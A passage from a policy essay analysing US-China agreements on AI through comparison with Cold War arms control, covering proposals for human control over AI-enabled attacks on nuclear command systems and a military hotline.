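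He also writes that the success of Cold War arms control depended on both countries understanding that they had an interest in preventing human annihilation, however hostile they were. This is a weaker condition than accepting vulnerability, since a government can want to avoid annihilation while building a missile shield, and it describes the officials of 1972 better. A shared interest in survival may be necessary for limits, but it was not enough in 1967, when Kosygin refused to limit defences even though he presumably wanted to avoid annihilation.

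Both accusations could be true. American officials might well want a treaty that preserves their lead, and Chinese officials might well want one that erodes it. The Pentagon similarly wanted the United States to have more missile defence sites than the Soviet Union, before Nixon and Kissinger settled for equal numbers. Equality is harder to define for AI, because equal limits on new chips would favour the country that already has more chips, while equal totals would require that country to give some up or wait for the other to catch up.

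### Proposals that would cost a little more

In September, before the Washington summit, two participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published proposals that go further than anything the governments have agreed. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines to stop AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes both proposals.

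Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen understanding show why this would help. Jiang's plan also includes a military hotline for cases in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. The first government could use the hotline to explain that the action was accidental or unauthorised, or to say that it was still investigating.

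These rules would leave each country's cyber weapons intact and restrict only who may launch them. They would still slow operations somewhat, and commanders who expect a war fought at machine speed may not accept the delay. Neither country could easily check whether a person had approved the other's intrusion, so compliance would depend mostly on self-interest. That interest is fairly strong for nuclear command systems, where a mistaken intrusion could start a war, but weaker for power grids and banks, which a government might want to attack early in a war over Taiwan.

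Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry is formally responsible for both AI and nuclear weapons, so it is the obvious office to handle them. In the United States, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility. But Chinese officials insist that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, so they might ask for relief from chip controls in return for any serious limit.

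### Agreement without acceptance

The two governments have so far acknowledged that they share dangers from accidents, misunderstanding and private groups that misuse AI, but they have not accepted being vulnerable to each other. Bessent's answer to hostile Chinese models is to keep American companies ahead, and Beijing's answer to American chip controls is to build its own chips. Both are attempts to reduce vulnerability, and both countries continued them while their leaders were meeting.

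Rivals can reach agreements on AI without accepting vulnerability or giving up the hope of winning. The record doesn't show that they could agree to limits on the same basis, because none of the agreed items restricts anything that either side is known to want. Bessent said as much after Shenzhen, when he told CNBC that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". The record also doesn't show which belief explains the reluctance to accept limits. A government that expected a decisive lead would sign these agreements and refuse to go further, but so would one that merely wanted to sell more software and had not yet thought hard about limits. The sale of H200 chips suggests that Washington is closer to the second.

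Countries can agree to communicate well before they agree to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed the ABM Treaty. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could start by publishing a joint text of what they agreed in Shenzhen. If that text required a person to approve any cyberattack on nuclear command systems, and defined approval, it would be the first of these agreements to make both armed forces give something up. An agreement to announce large training runs in advance would require the country leading in AI to give up more, and would be much better evidence that Washington no longer expected a short lead to be decisive.
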